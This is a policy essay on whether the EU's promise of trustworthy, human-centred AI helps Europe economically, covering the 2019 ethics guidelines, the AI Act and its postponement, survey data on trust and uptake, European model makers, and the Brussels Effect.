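# Is "trustworthy, human-centred AI" a European advantage or a cover for falling behind?

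## What Europe promised, and how the promise changed from 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, the European Union has used the terms "trustworthy AI" and "human-centred AI" to describe its approach to artificial intelligence. An expert group of the European Commission defined trustworthy AI in 2019 as lawful, ethical and robust. Human-centred AI ("human-centric" in EU documents) serves people and leaves them in control. Both terms come with an economic promise. The United States and China have more capital, more computing power and stronger models, but the Commission and many European researchers have argued that Europe can compete by making AI that people trust. Critics think Europe uses this language to console itself for falling behind. Some also blame the lag on the rules the EU wrote in the name of trustworthy AI.

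The promise only works if three things hold:

1. Trust makes people and companies use and buy more AI, and in particular more European AI.
2. European rules spread abroad, because companies apply them worldwide or other lawmakers copy them (the "Brussels Effect"), and this helps European firms in some way that it does not help their rivals.
3. The rules bring European firms more than they cost.

These can come apart. A strict law might make Germans more comfortable with an American chatbot and do nothing for a developer in Munich.

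### Trust and money in the plans of 2018

France moved first, in March 2018, when Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, published *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, a report commissioned by the French prime minister. Villani wanted the state to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence, and to open up the data that firms in those sectors would need. He also called for a supercomputer for AI research, better pay for young researchers, and a way for outside experts to audit algorithms. President Emmanuel Macron responded by promising €1.5 billion of public money up to 2022.

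Four weeks later, the European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the EU's first AI strategy. In it, the Commission conceded that the EU lagged behind China and the US on investment, according to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*, and promised more money and an ethical and legal framework. The sums were small at first. The law firm Covington (2018) put the Commission's contribution at €1.5 billion by 2020, which the Commission hoped would attract at least €500 million from private investors.

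The targets grew in December 2018, when the Commission and the member states agreed on a Coordinated Plan. They aimed for at least €20 billion of public and private investment by the end of 2020 and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade, according to the news site EUbusiness. The Commission warned in the plan that without a major effort Europe risked a brain drain and "being a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". It said it wanted to lead the world in "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI", putting technical leadership ahead of ethics.

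Researchers had a similar bargain in mind. In 2018 Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, in *A European Vision for AI*, called for CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories with centres of excellence and a central hub. The founders wanted "AI made in Europe" to become a brand. CLAIRE still says it wants to be as widely recognised as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Experts in artificial intelligence sign letter*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Holger Hoos explained the human-centred part by saying that Europe needed AI that "complements human intelligence rather than replaces it". In the same text Morten Irgens said that European industry was well placed to deploy AI, and that the open question was whether it would deploy technology from elsewhere.

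Human-centred AI in this sense was an expensive research programme, and it was as much a part of the European vision of 2018 as ethics was. After more than 100 representatives of the field met in Brussels, CLAIRE demanded "bold and disruptive steps" and a concentrated effort instead of the usual grants to many separate projects.

### Seven requirements and the missing red lines

The Commission also appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Of the three components, it left "lawful" mostly to the lawyers and worked on the other two. From four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) it derived seven requirements for any AI system:

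- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

A voluntary list of questions followed, which companies could use to check their own systems. The experts expected firms that used it to profit, and wrote of "responsible competitiveness". In June 2019 they added 33 recommendations on policy and investment, covering research funding, data and computing facilities, skills, and finance for young companies. Like CLAIRE, the expert group asked for both trust and money. The Commission kept both in the subtitle of its 2020 white paper on AI, "A European approach to excellence and trust".

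Funding did not keep pace with the promise. CLAIRE got no central hub. Instead, in 2020 the Commission put about €50 million into several networks of research centres, which was close to the scattered funding the researchers had complained about. In *EU Artificial Intelligence Ambition* (2024), the European Court of Auditors found that the gap in AI investment between the US and the EU had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, and that the Commission had no proper system for tracking what its spending achieved. The auditors' figure predates the boom in generative AI, so it is weak evidence of the gap today. It does show that Europe was already falling short on investment, which was half of its programme, before it had an AI law that could be blamed for the shortfall.

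Meanwhile Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the expert group, had attacked the other half from inside. He published *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, as the guidelines came out. By "ethics washing" he meant that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time, distract the public and put off effective regulation. His evidence was the fate of the "red lines", a list of things Europe should never do with AI. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, had the task of drafting the list, which included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

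According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä first asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Then industry representatives, and other members who wanted a positive vision, insisted on removing "red lines" too. The group dropped some items and softened the rest, and the published guidelines use the term "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger also pointed out that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. This is one participant's account of a negotiation he lost, though the published wording is consistent with it. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world so far, though people who quote his criticism tend to leave this out.

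Defenders can fairly reply that binding law followed. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its preamble refers to the seven requirements, and several of them became legal duties, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. The Act also bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines. But it exempts military AI, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons, and it has no general ban on systems that people cannot control. If the guidelines were meant to prevent regulation, they failed. It is harder to judge whether they weakened the law, because nobody can observe what law would have followed if the group had included fewer companies.

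### The AI Act and its first timetable

The Act sorts AI by the risk of its use. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, harmful manipulation and most emotion recognition at work. Makers of high-risk systems, for uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, must manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the rules before they sell it. A third tier carries only disclosure duties, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine. All other uses carry no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. It adds extra duties for the most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply in more detail. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for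 general-purpose models from August 2025. Most high-risk duties were to follow in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2027.

The seven requirements thus acquired legal force mainly through the high-risk tier, and that was the tier the EU went on to postpone.

### The turn to competitiveness

The mood in Brussels had shifted by then. Some governments had tried in 2023 to soften the rules for general-purpose models, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had named regulation as a possible cause of Europe's problems. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, leaders focused on investment. Macron announced €109 billion for France, much of it from foreign investors such as the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian fund Brookfield. The Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion across Europe, of which companies and investors had pledged €150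 billion. The 2018 target of €20 billion a year also comes to €200 billion over ten years. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting* still mentioned trust, but presented it as a selling point, grouping AI with the "excellent and safe products" that Europe already sells, such as medicines, planes and cars.

In April 2025, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* called trustworthy and human-centric AI "pivotal for economic growth". No earlier document states the economic claim so directly. The Apply AI Strategy followed in October and covered the use of AI in industry and public services. In it, the Commission noted that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. It wanted to raise that figure and reduce reliance on American and Chinese technology, as Cyprus Mail's *EU rolls out $1.1 billion plan to ramp up AI* (2025) reported. The strategy came with €1 billion,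 most of which was to come from the existing Horizon research programme, according to The Sun Malaysia's *EU pushes key sectors to adopt made in Europe AI*. It was therefore largely a decision about how to spend money the EU already had.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. One argument for delay was that the technical standards firms need to prove compliance were late. On 7 May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to move the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. They also weakened some duties for industry, according to Köver's *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026), but added a ban on applications that make sexualised deepfakes. The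 Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). That month Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, was still saying that Europe could speed up and keep its core rules, as Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) describes.

Digital-rights groups did not believe it. When the Commission presented its wider digital package, 127 civil-society organisations called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The delay worries them because a job applicant rejected by an algorithm in 2026 cannot count on the high-risk duties, which do not apply until December 2027. Under the Act's transition rules, most systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, so a later start exempts more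 systems.

Trade unions objected more narrowly to the Omnibus taking AI-equipped machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly. The Commission now has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's separate law on machinery. Until then, manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards voluntarily, but Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that a standard cannot create a protection that no law guarantees. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to brake when a person steps in front of it, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

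Orgalim, which represents Europe's engineering firms, argues in *Industrial AI as the bridge to Europe’s digital future* that product-safety laws already cover machinery and medical devices, so the AI Act adds a second set of rules that brings paperwork and confusion without making anyone safer. It cites German figures in which one in three industrial companies that use AI call EU rules a serious obstacle, and 42% are considering investing outside the EU as a result. A lobby group chose to publish these figures, and they record what companies say they intend, so they can't show how much investment has left. The Omnibus gave industry much of what it wanted on machinery. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that companies still found the whole deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

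Both complaints can be right, because a postponement takes protection away now and still leaves companies with the cost of complying later. It also hurts the firms that believed the 2018 promise and prepared early, which neither camp discusses much. If trustworthiness was going to set those firms apart in August 2026, they now have to wait for that advantage.

### The "human-centric blueprint" of November 2026

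In 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens and once ran the software company SAP. According to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*, critics said the Commission was letting the lobby that had just weakened the AI Act write policy. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the post is unpaid and ends in March 2027, and Snabe suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the American software firm C3.ai to take it.

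He was due to report in March 2027 but delivered early, on 30 November 2026, because AI was moving so fast. The title is *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity – A Human-Centric Blueprint*. It rests on three principles, which EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists: AI must preserve human agency, deliver real value and shared prosperity, and serve people. Ten initiatives follow, each with a vision for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) names them all:

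- Six concern parts of the economy: healthcare, transport, advanced manufacturing, food production, defence and space, and robotics.
- Four concern the technology underneath: AI models, AI governance, compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) and semiconductors.

Snabe was blunter about Europe's position than the Commission had been in 2018. He concluded that Europe is "far behind" the US and China in developing AI and has 12 to 18 months to gain momentum in using it, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe was "maybe" behind on the most advanced models but very well placed to apply AI. This promise differs from CLAIRE's. Irgens assumed that European industry could apply AI and worried about who would build it. The blueprint raises the same worry about robotics, warning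 that without European systems Europe's factories will run on foreign models and platforms, as Bracy reports in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*. The Coordinated Plan gave almost the same warning eight years earlier.

The most ambitious target is for compute. Snabe wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing power to rise from under 5% today to 15% in 2030. The world total is growing too, and even if it only quadrupled by 2030, Europe would need over twelve times the computing power it has now. The EU has 19 smaller "AI factories" and in July 2026 opened a call for up to seven "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money that should draw in at least €20 billion from private investors. Foreign-owned data centres in France would raise Europe's share but do little for its digital sovereignty, the ability to run essential services without depending on a foreign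 company or government.

The economist Philippe Aghion, the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others had already proposed the 15% figure in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. Their document, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), proposes the 15% target but lists "how to ensure human-centric AI development and deployment" among the important questions it leaves out.

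The "human-centric" blueprint is not binding. *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (Gaveas, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments until 22 January 2027 and plans a first review of progress in March. The article also mentions proposals to reform taxes and the welfare state. These reforms could give "shared prosperity" some substance, but they would need the agreement of national governments, which guard their powers in these areas closely.

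The meaning of "human-centric" has also changed. Hoos wanted AI to complement people rather than replace them. Rhein-Zeitung's *Von der Leyens KI-Berater will unmenschliche Jobs ersetzen* (2026) reports that Snabe wants to use AI first where workers are scarce and to replace jobs he considers inhuman. There is a humane case for this, since European health care is short of about 1.2 million doctors, nurses and midwives, by the blueprint's count, and a robot that lifts patients may reduce the strain on nurses' backs. Still, if the term can cover both replacing workers and declining to replace them, it rules out very little by itself.

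The AI Act is more exact. Its article on human oversight requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the person in charge can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. An inspector can check whether the system meets this requirement. It is probably the clearest commitment Europe has made under the phrase "trustworthy, human-centred AI", but the Omnibus delayed it until December 2027 at the earliest.

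Snabe's other idea for giving the word practical meaning is to certify AI models, which he proposes alongside simpler rules, better data sharing and targeted finance. Certification can fit with simpler rules if a single certificate is enough, because hospitals then have less to check for themselves and manufacturers have less to file. If the certificate comes on top of the existing assessments, Orgalim's members will have a third set of rules for the same brake. Much also depends on what the certificate tests. An American or Chinese model could earn a label for accuracy and security as easily as a European one. A label for human oversight would be closer to what the expert group had in mind in 2019, but it would help European suppliers only if buyers cared enough to choose by it.

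## Whether trust makes people and companies use European AI

The economic case for trustworthy AI depends on four steps:

1. Rules make AI systems safer.
2. People notice, and trust AI more.
3. People and companies that trust AI more also use it more.
4. When they choose a product, they prefer a European one.

Nobody can properly test the first step yet, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. Every survey and sales figure so far comes from a time when much of the Act's protection was not yet in force, so neither low trust in 2025 nor rising use proves whether the rules reassure people.

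### Many people use AI without trusting it

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. People can, for example, use a chatbot to draft a letter and then check every line. More trust might still lead people to use AI more, or for more serious purposes.

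Strict rules do not appear to have given Europe more trust in AI than other places. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. India and Nigeria were among the most trusting countries, and neither has a law like the AI Act. For a closer comparison, the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that half of Italians and half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, although Italy is under the AI Act and the United States has no general federal law on AI.

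Defenders of the European approach can cite another Pew finding that, in the median country, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. But people who trust the EU to keep ChatGPT in check have, if anything, less reason to look for an alternative to it.

Within the EU, people seem to want both AI and rules for it. In a Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people in spring 2024, 62% took a positive view of robots and AI at work, while 84% said that AI there needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. (It is hard to imagine many people answering that it needs careless management.)

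The best survey evidence for the Commission's mechanism comes from *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier 17-country study by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland, also with KPMG. People who believed that existing laws and institutions make AI safe were more likely to trust it, and this belief predicted trust better than their knowledge of AI or the benefits they expected. People who trusted AI were more willing to accept it. However, the researchers surveyed each person only once, so they could not establish which came first. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year without trouble may come to trust it, and may then assume that it is regulated. Age, education, or an employer who provides licences and training could also raise both trust and use.

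*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) avoids some of these problems by using an experiment. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues showed 302 people AI systems with and without a label from an independent auditor. The label raised both trust and stated willingness to use the system, and it mattered more where the stakes were high. This supports the certification idea in the Snabe blueprint, though participants only said what they would do.

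### One law and very different levels of uptake

According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the share of EU firms with ten or more employees that use at least one AI technology rose from 8.0% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. The share varies widely between countries. In 2025 it was 42.0% in Denmark, 37.8% in Finland and 35.0% in Sweden, but below 9% in Bulgaria and Poland and 5.2% in Romania.

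The same AI Act covers all of these firms, so it cannot explain why Danish firms are eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian ones. Firm size cannot explain all of the gap either. Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, put uptake among large companies at around 70% in Finland and about a third in France and Italy. They point to national conditions and digital maturity instead.

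This is useful evidence against the claim that European law makes high uptake impossible. It is weaker evidence that the law does no harm, because a rule that cut uptake by a fifth in every country would leave the ranking unchanged. The spread between countries also gives little support to the theory that trust drives uptake. Finns were the least willing to trust AI of all 17 nations in the 2023 Queensland study, yet two years later Finnish firms ranked second in the EU for using it. However, the people who answer surveys are mostly not the ones who buy software for companies.

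The reasons firms give for not using AI suggest a more ordinary explanation. In Eurostat's data, lack of expertise ranks ahead of unclear legal consequences, worries about data protection, and cost. Byrne and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of EU financial firms in which 78% of managers said their teams lacked the skills to integrate generative AI. Eurostat asks only firms that considered AI and decided against it, so its data leave out the many firms that never considered it. Still, unclear legal consequences are a problem for the theory that rules reassure buyers. A company that can't tell what the law requires may well wait, and the repeated changes to the AI Act's timetable have probably added to the uncertainty.

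Comparisons with the United States often go wrong because surveys define "using AI" differently. Byrne and colleagues mention an estimate that more than a third of European businesses used AI in 2023, but Eurostat found 8.0% that year. The US Census Bureau includes firms with fewer than ten employees and asks about the previous two weeks, so its figures can't be compared directly with Eurostat's. The European Investment Bank asks European and American firms the same questions. In its 2025 survey, a little over a third of firms in each place used AI, but the American users applied it in more parts of their business.

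### Do buyers pay for trustworthiness?

Byrne and colleagues say in their market analysis that there are no independent data on the growth of trustworthy AI as a market of its own. Any proof that trustworthy AI sells ought to be in this analysis, which the Big Data Value Association, a European group of companies and research centres, published in December 2025. Its many authors, including staff of the German research centre DFKI, favour the European approach and write of a "first-mover" advantage for firms that meet the AI Act early. Yet they also say it is uncertain whether compliance will turn into a market advantage.

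Analysts can measure sales of tools for AI governance, such as software that detects bias or writes compliance documents, but their estimates differ widely. One puts the world market for governance and risk management at $2.1 billion in 2023, and another puts AI governance at $0.9 billion in 2024, presumably because the analysts drew the boundaries differently. These sales don't show that customers prefer trustworthy AI. If a bank buys an auditing tool because the law requires an audit, the purchase is a cost of regulation. The seller, which may be European, benefits, but the bank's own customers may not know about the audit or care about it.

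Experiments on what consumers would pay are rare. Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary AI assistants with different features and prices. They found that people were willing to pay for explainable AI but not for green AI (*Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, but Not for Green AI*, 2022). So at least one of the expert group's seven requirements, transparency, has some value to buyers. But the choices were hypothetical, and the differences between the assistants were easy to see, whereas in a shop or an app store few people can tell how explainable a product is before they buy it.

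People's actual choices look less encouraging. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, and no European chatbot has nearly as many. Many of these people use a free version, so they may be choosing on habit and quality without considering price or trust.

Public authorities could create the missing demand by requiring trustworthy systems. In 2025 the Commission published model contract clauses that a city or ministry can use to require documentation and human oversight when it buys AI. The clauses are voluntary, and an American supplier can agree to them too. Authorities also have limited freedom to favour a European bidder, because the EU and the United States have both joined a World Trade Organization agreement that opens many public contracts to each other's firms.

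### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Ecosia

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the closest thing Europe has to a rival to the American model makers. Its main selling point is independence. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) described the company's October 2026 release as a bet on EU sovereignty in a race between the United States and China. In February 2026 the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *Financial Times* that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year before. OpenAI's was more than $20 billion by then, roughly fifty times as much. Mistral's revenue doesn't show how many customers chose it for sovereignty and how many for price or service.

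Mistral offers customers a European supplier more than a higher standard of transparency, and it is not obviously more trustworthy than its competitors by the expert group's standards. It publishes the weights of many models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run them. But it kept the training data for its Mistral 3 models secret. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, called this "open-washing" and argued that nobody can properly test a model's performance or legal compliance without documented data.

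Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, made much the same offer to German companies and ministries, and announced more than $500 million of funding in 2023. Less than a year later it stopped competing with the big general-purpose models and began helping customers deploy AI, including models made by others. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business. In December 2025 Byrne and colleagues still listed Aleph Alpha as a maker of foundation models that reflect European standards. In April 2026 the German press reported plans for a merger with Cohere, a Canadian developer.

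Ecosia is a harder case for believers in European AI because it looks like the ideal customer. The Berlin search engine spends its profits on climate projects and says it has 20 million users. In May 2026 it moved its AI from OpenAI to Mistral. Ecosia's *Our AI just got even better* cited independence from "political whims", lower energy use and stronger privacy, but did not name the supplier. It promised users that they would not have to compromise on performance or their values.

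That lasted five months. In October Ecosia replaced Mistral with several open-weight models, including the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi. According to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026), the founder, Christian Kroll, complained of overloaded servers and disappointing quality, and said the switch had improved results and roughly halved costs. Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, adds complaints about French nuclear power and even sovereignty.

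The complaint about sovereignty makes more sense given that Ecosia gets the new models through Melious, a German platform. Melious hosts open-weight models on European infrastructure and promises to keep data under European jurisdiction, out of reach of foreign governments. Ecosia therefore still has a European host, though it dropped the European developer. It could in principle have used Mistral's own open-weight models under a similar arrangement, which suggests that it switched because of quality and cost.

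Ecosia is only one search engine, and Kroll was criticising the models it had been using since May, before the October release. Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, went the opposite way in September 2026, when it announced a partnership with Mistral and argued that people need a real choice of AI models. Two days later, Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) covered a Mozilla report which found open models gaining on cost, capability and adoption. That is good for Mistral, which makes open models, but also for the Chinese models that replaced Mistral's at Ecosia.

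### A supplier that no foreign government can switch off

In debates about digital sovereignty, "trust" also means confidence that a system will remain available. A hospital may trust an American model to be accurate and fair, and still worry that the US government could cut off access to it. The expert group's 2019 guidelines did little to address that worry, which was easy to dismiss as theoretical until 2026.

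On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), this applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic turned off both models for every customer, Americans included, to be sure of complying. People often describe this as Washington cutting off Europe, which is not quite accurate. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026).

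The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national-security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the directive (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). While access was still in doubt, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires" (Euronews, *America can switch off the world's AI*, 2026).

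The damage was limited because the directive covered two models and companies could fall back on older models or on competitors. But the directive showed that the risk was real. A contract with Anthropic gave no protection because Anthropic had to obey the directive, and compliance with the AI Act would not have helped either.

For European suppliers, lower exposure to American export controls is a better selling point than safety or ethics. An American company can meet every requirement of the AI Act, in which case the Act gives its European rivals no advantage, but it remains subject to American export controls. A European company can reduce its exposure to those controls, though it can't eliminate it while it depends on American chips.

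Open-weight models weaken even this advantage, because nobody can remotely delete a copy that runs on a server in Frankfurt, wherever the model was made. But *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) argues that technical sovereignty takes more than a licence, and also depends on the team, shared development and governance, and a product strategy. A firm that has only downloaded a model can keep using it but may be unable to repair or improve it.

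### Build, secure access or adopt

A scenario called *Europe 2031* appeared on 11 June 2026, one day before the American directive. The Belgian author Jo Caudron, who published a reply, says it was written by researchers with links to MIT, Google DeepMind and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. By his account, it follows a European civil servant who fails to persuade her superiors to invest in AI faster, and by 2031 the EU is close to falling apart. The proposed remedy is to make Europe the best place in the world to build data centres, with special zones and lighter regulation.

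*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, written between May and September 2026, starts from a similar fear. It mainly argues that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It covers both building such models in Europe and securing access to foreign ones, but concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. It does not cover how to get businesses to adopt AI.

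In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron answers *Europe 2031* by arguing that Europe should not be in the frontier race at all. He compares the most powerful models to a Ferrari, which is of little use to someone planning public transport in Paris. He argues that most firms and governments could do their everyday work with last year's models, so less capable models may be just as useful to them. He wants Europe to run a "marathon" towards the best use of AI. He also warns that if Europe fills its planned data centres with American chips and models, every euro spent on catching up will make it more dependent.

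The events of June support him on access guarantees. Any guarantee worth having must come from Washington, not from a company. His legal argument is less exact, since the two laws he names, the Cloud Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, mainly let American authorities obtain data, while the power used in June came from export controls. His claim that no superpower could use its lead in AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order is weaker, because Washington withdrew two leading models from foreigners for 19 days without that result.

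The same dispute divides European companies. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission President von der Leyen leans towards using AI rather than building leading models, and that Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic. Mensch of Mistral answered in October with an essay called "Build or surrender", in which he argued that Europe had already made this mistake with the internet by building applications while others built the platforms. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he warned Europe would be living on "leftovers", and that Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL agreed that Europe needs its own models. Each executive is recommending the policy that suits his business, since Legora buys models while Mistral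 and DeepL make them.

Antonio Calcara takes a middle position in *The AI Storm* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS. He wants Europe to concentrate on its industrial strengths while investing enough in chips, computing and models to reduce its dependence gradually. He also thinks governments should win public support for AI by being open about its risks and the costs of the transition, which is close to the original idea of trustworthy AI.

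How far Caudron's plan can work depends on whether companies outside Europe keep publishing their models. Last year's model is good enough for most offices, but somebody has to keep publishing newer ones, and Ecosia now relies partly on Chinese companies for that. If those companies stopped, European firms could keep using the copies they have, but somebody in Europe would have to train replacements as those copies became outdated. That would take the skills and computing power that Mensch wants to keep.

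## Whether European AI rules spread abroad and help Europe

Even if few buyers choose European AI because they trust it, European firms could still gain if other countries adopted the EU's rules, because they would already comply while their foreign competitors would have to catch up. This hope is older than the AI Act. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, called for an AI law modelled on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that many countries had imitated. The European Commission still writes on its *AI Act* page that the law positions Europe "to play a leading role globally".

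### How the Brussels Effect works

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012. The effect can be de facto, when companies apply EU rules worldwide because one product is simpler than two. Many websites outside Europe ask all their visitors for consent to cookies for this reason, as Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* explains. It can also be de jure, when other governments copy the rules into their own law. Bradford's conditions for the de facto effect are roughly these:

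- The EU market is too large for companies to give up.
- The EU has the expertise to write good rules and the means to enforce them.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies cannot escape by moving, because the rules follow the European customer.
- Making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe.

Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes companies that choose to apply EU rules abroad from those legally required to follow them. Some EU laws apply directly to companies outside the EU, so a Californian firm that follows the AI Act for its customers in Berlin is obeying a law that binds it. Whether the firm is also exporting the rules by choice depends on whether it follows them for its customers in Chicago.

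### The predictions of 2022

While the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when a company would apply it worldwide. A company that decides the EU is worth staying in can sell the EU version of its product everywhere or keep a laxer version for other markets. Selling only the EU version means paying for compliance where no law requires it, and some foreign customers may like that version less. Keeping two versions means duplicating work, at a cost that depends on how much of the system has to change. A developer can easily switch off a notice telling Americans they are talking to a chatbot, but a rule that affects how a model is trained might force the developer to train it twice.

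Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply EU rules outside the EU for medical devices, some software for managing workers, and some legal technology. They expected little effect abroad from the Act's bans or from its rules for credit scoring and government systems, whose suppliers mostly serve one region. They thought developers of general-purpose models might follow EU rules worldwide if the final law covered those models and compliance had to be built in early. They also thought close trading partners would copy parts of the Act and California might, but the US federal government probably would not.

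The forecast about Washington has held. Nobody can yet check the forecasts about worker management or medical devices, because the EU has postponed the duties that would cause the effect. The delay also counts against Siegmann and Anderljung's assumption that the EU has high regulatory capacity.

### What South Korea and California borrowed

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after the EU's AI Act entered into force. In *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis writes that the Korean law borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but not its heavy checks before launch. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026, is further from the European design.

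| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | High-risk uses and general-purpose models | "High-impact" uses | Frontier models |
| Before release | Proof of compliance for high-risk systems; evaluation of the most capable models | A risk review filed with the ministry; outside certification is optional | Publication of a safety framework and a report on the model |
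| Bans | Nine practices | None | None |
| Highest fine | 7% of worldwide turnover | ₩30 million (about €21,000) | $1 million per violation |

South Korea also combined its legal obligations for AI with tax breaks and research money to help Korean AI companies grow. A government can evidently like the European idea of sorting AI by risk and still consider most of the enforcement unnecessary.

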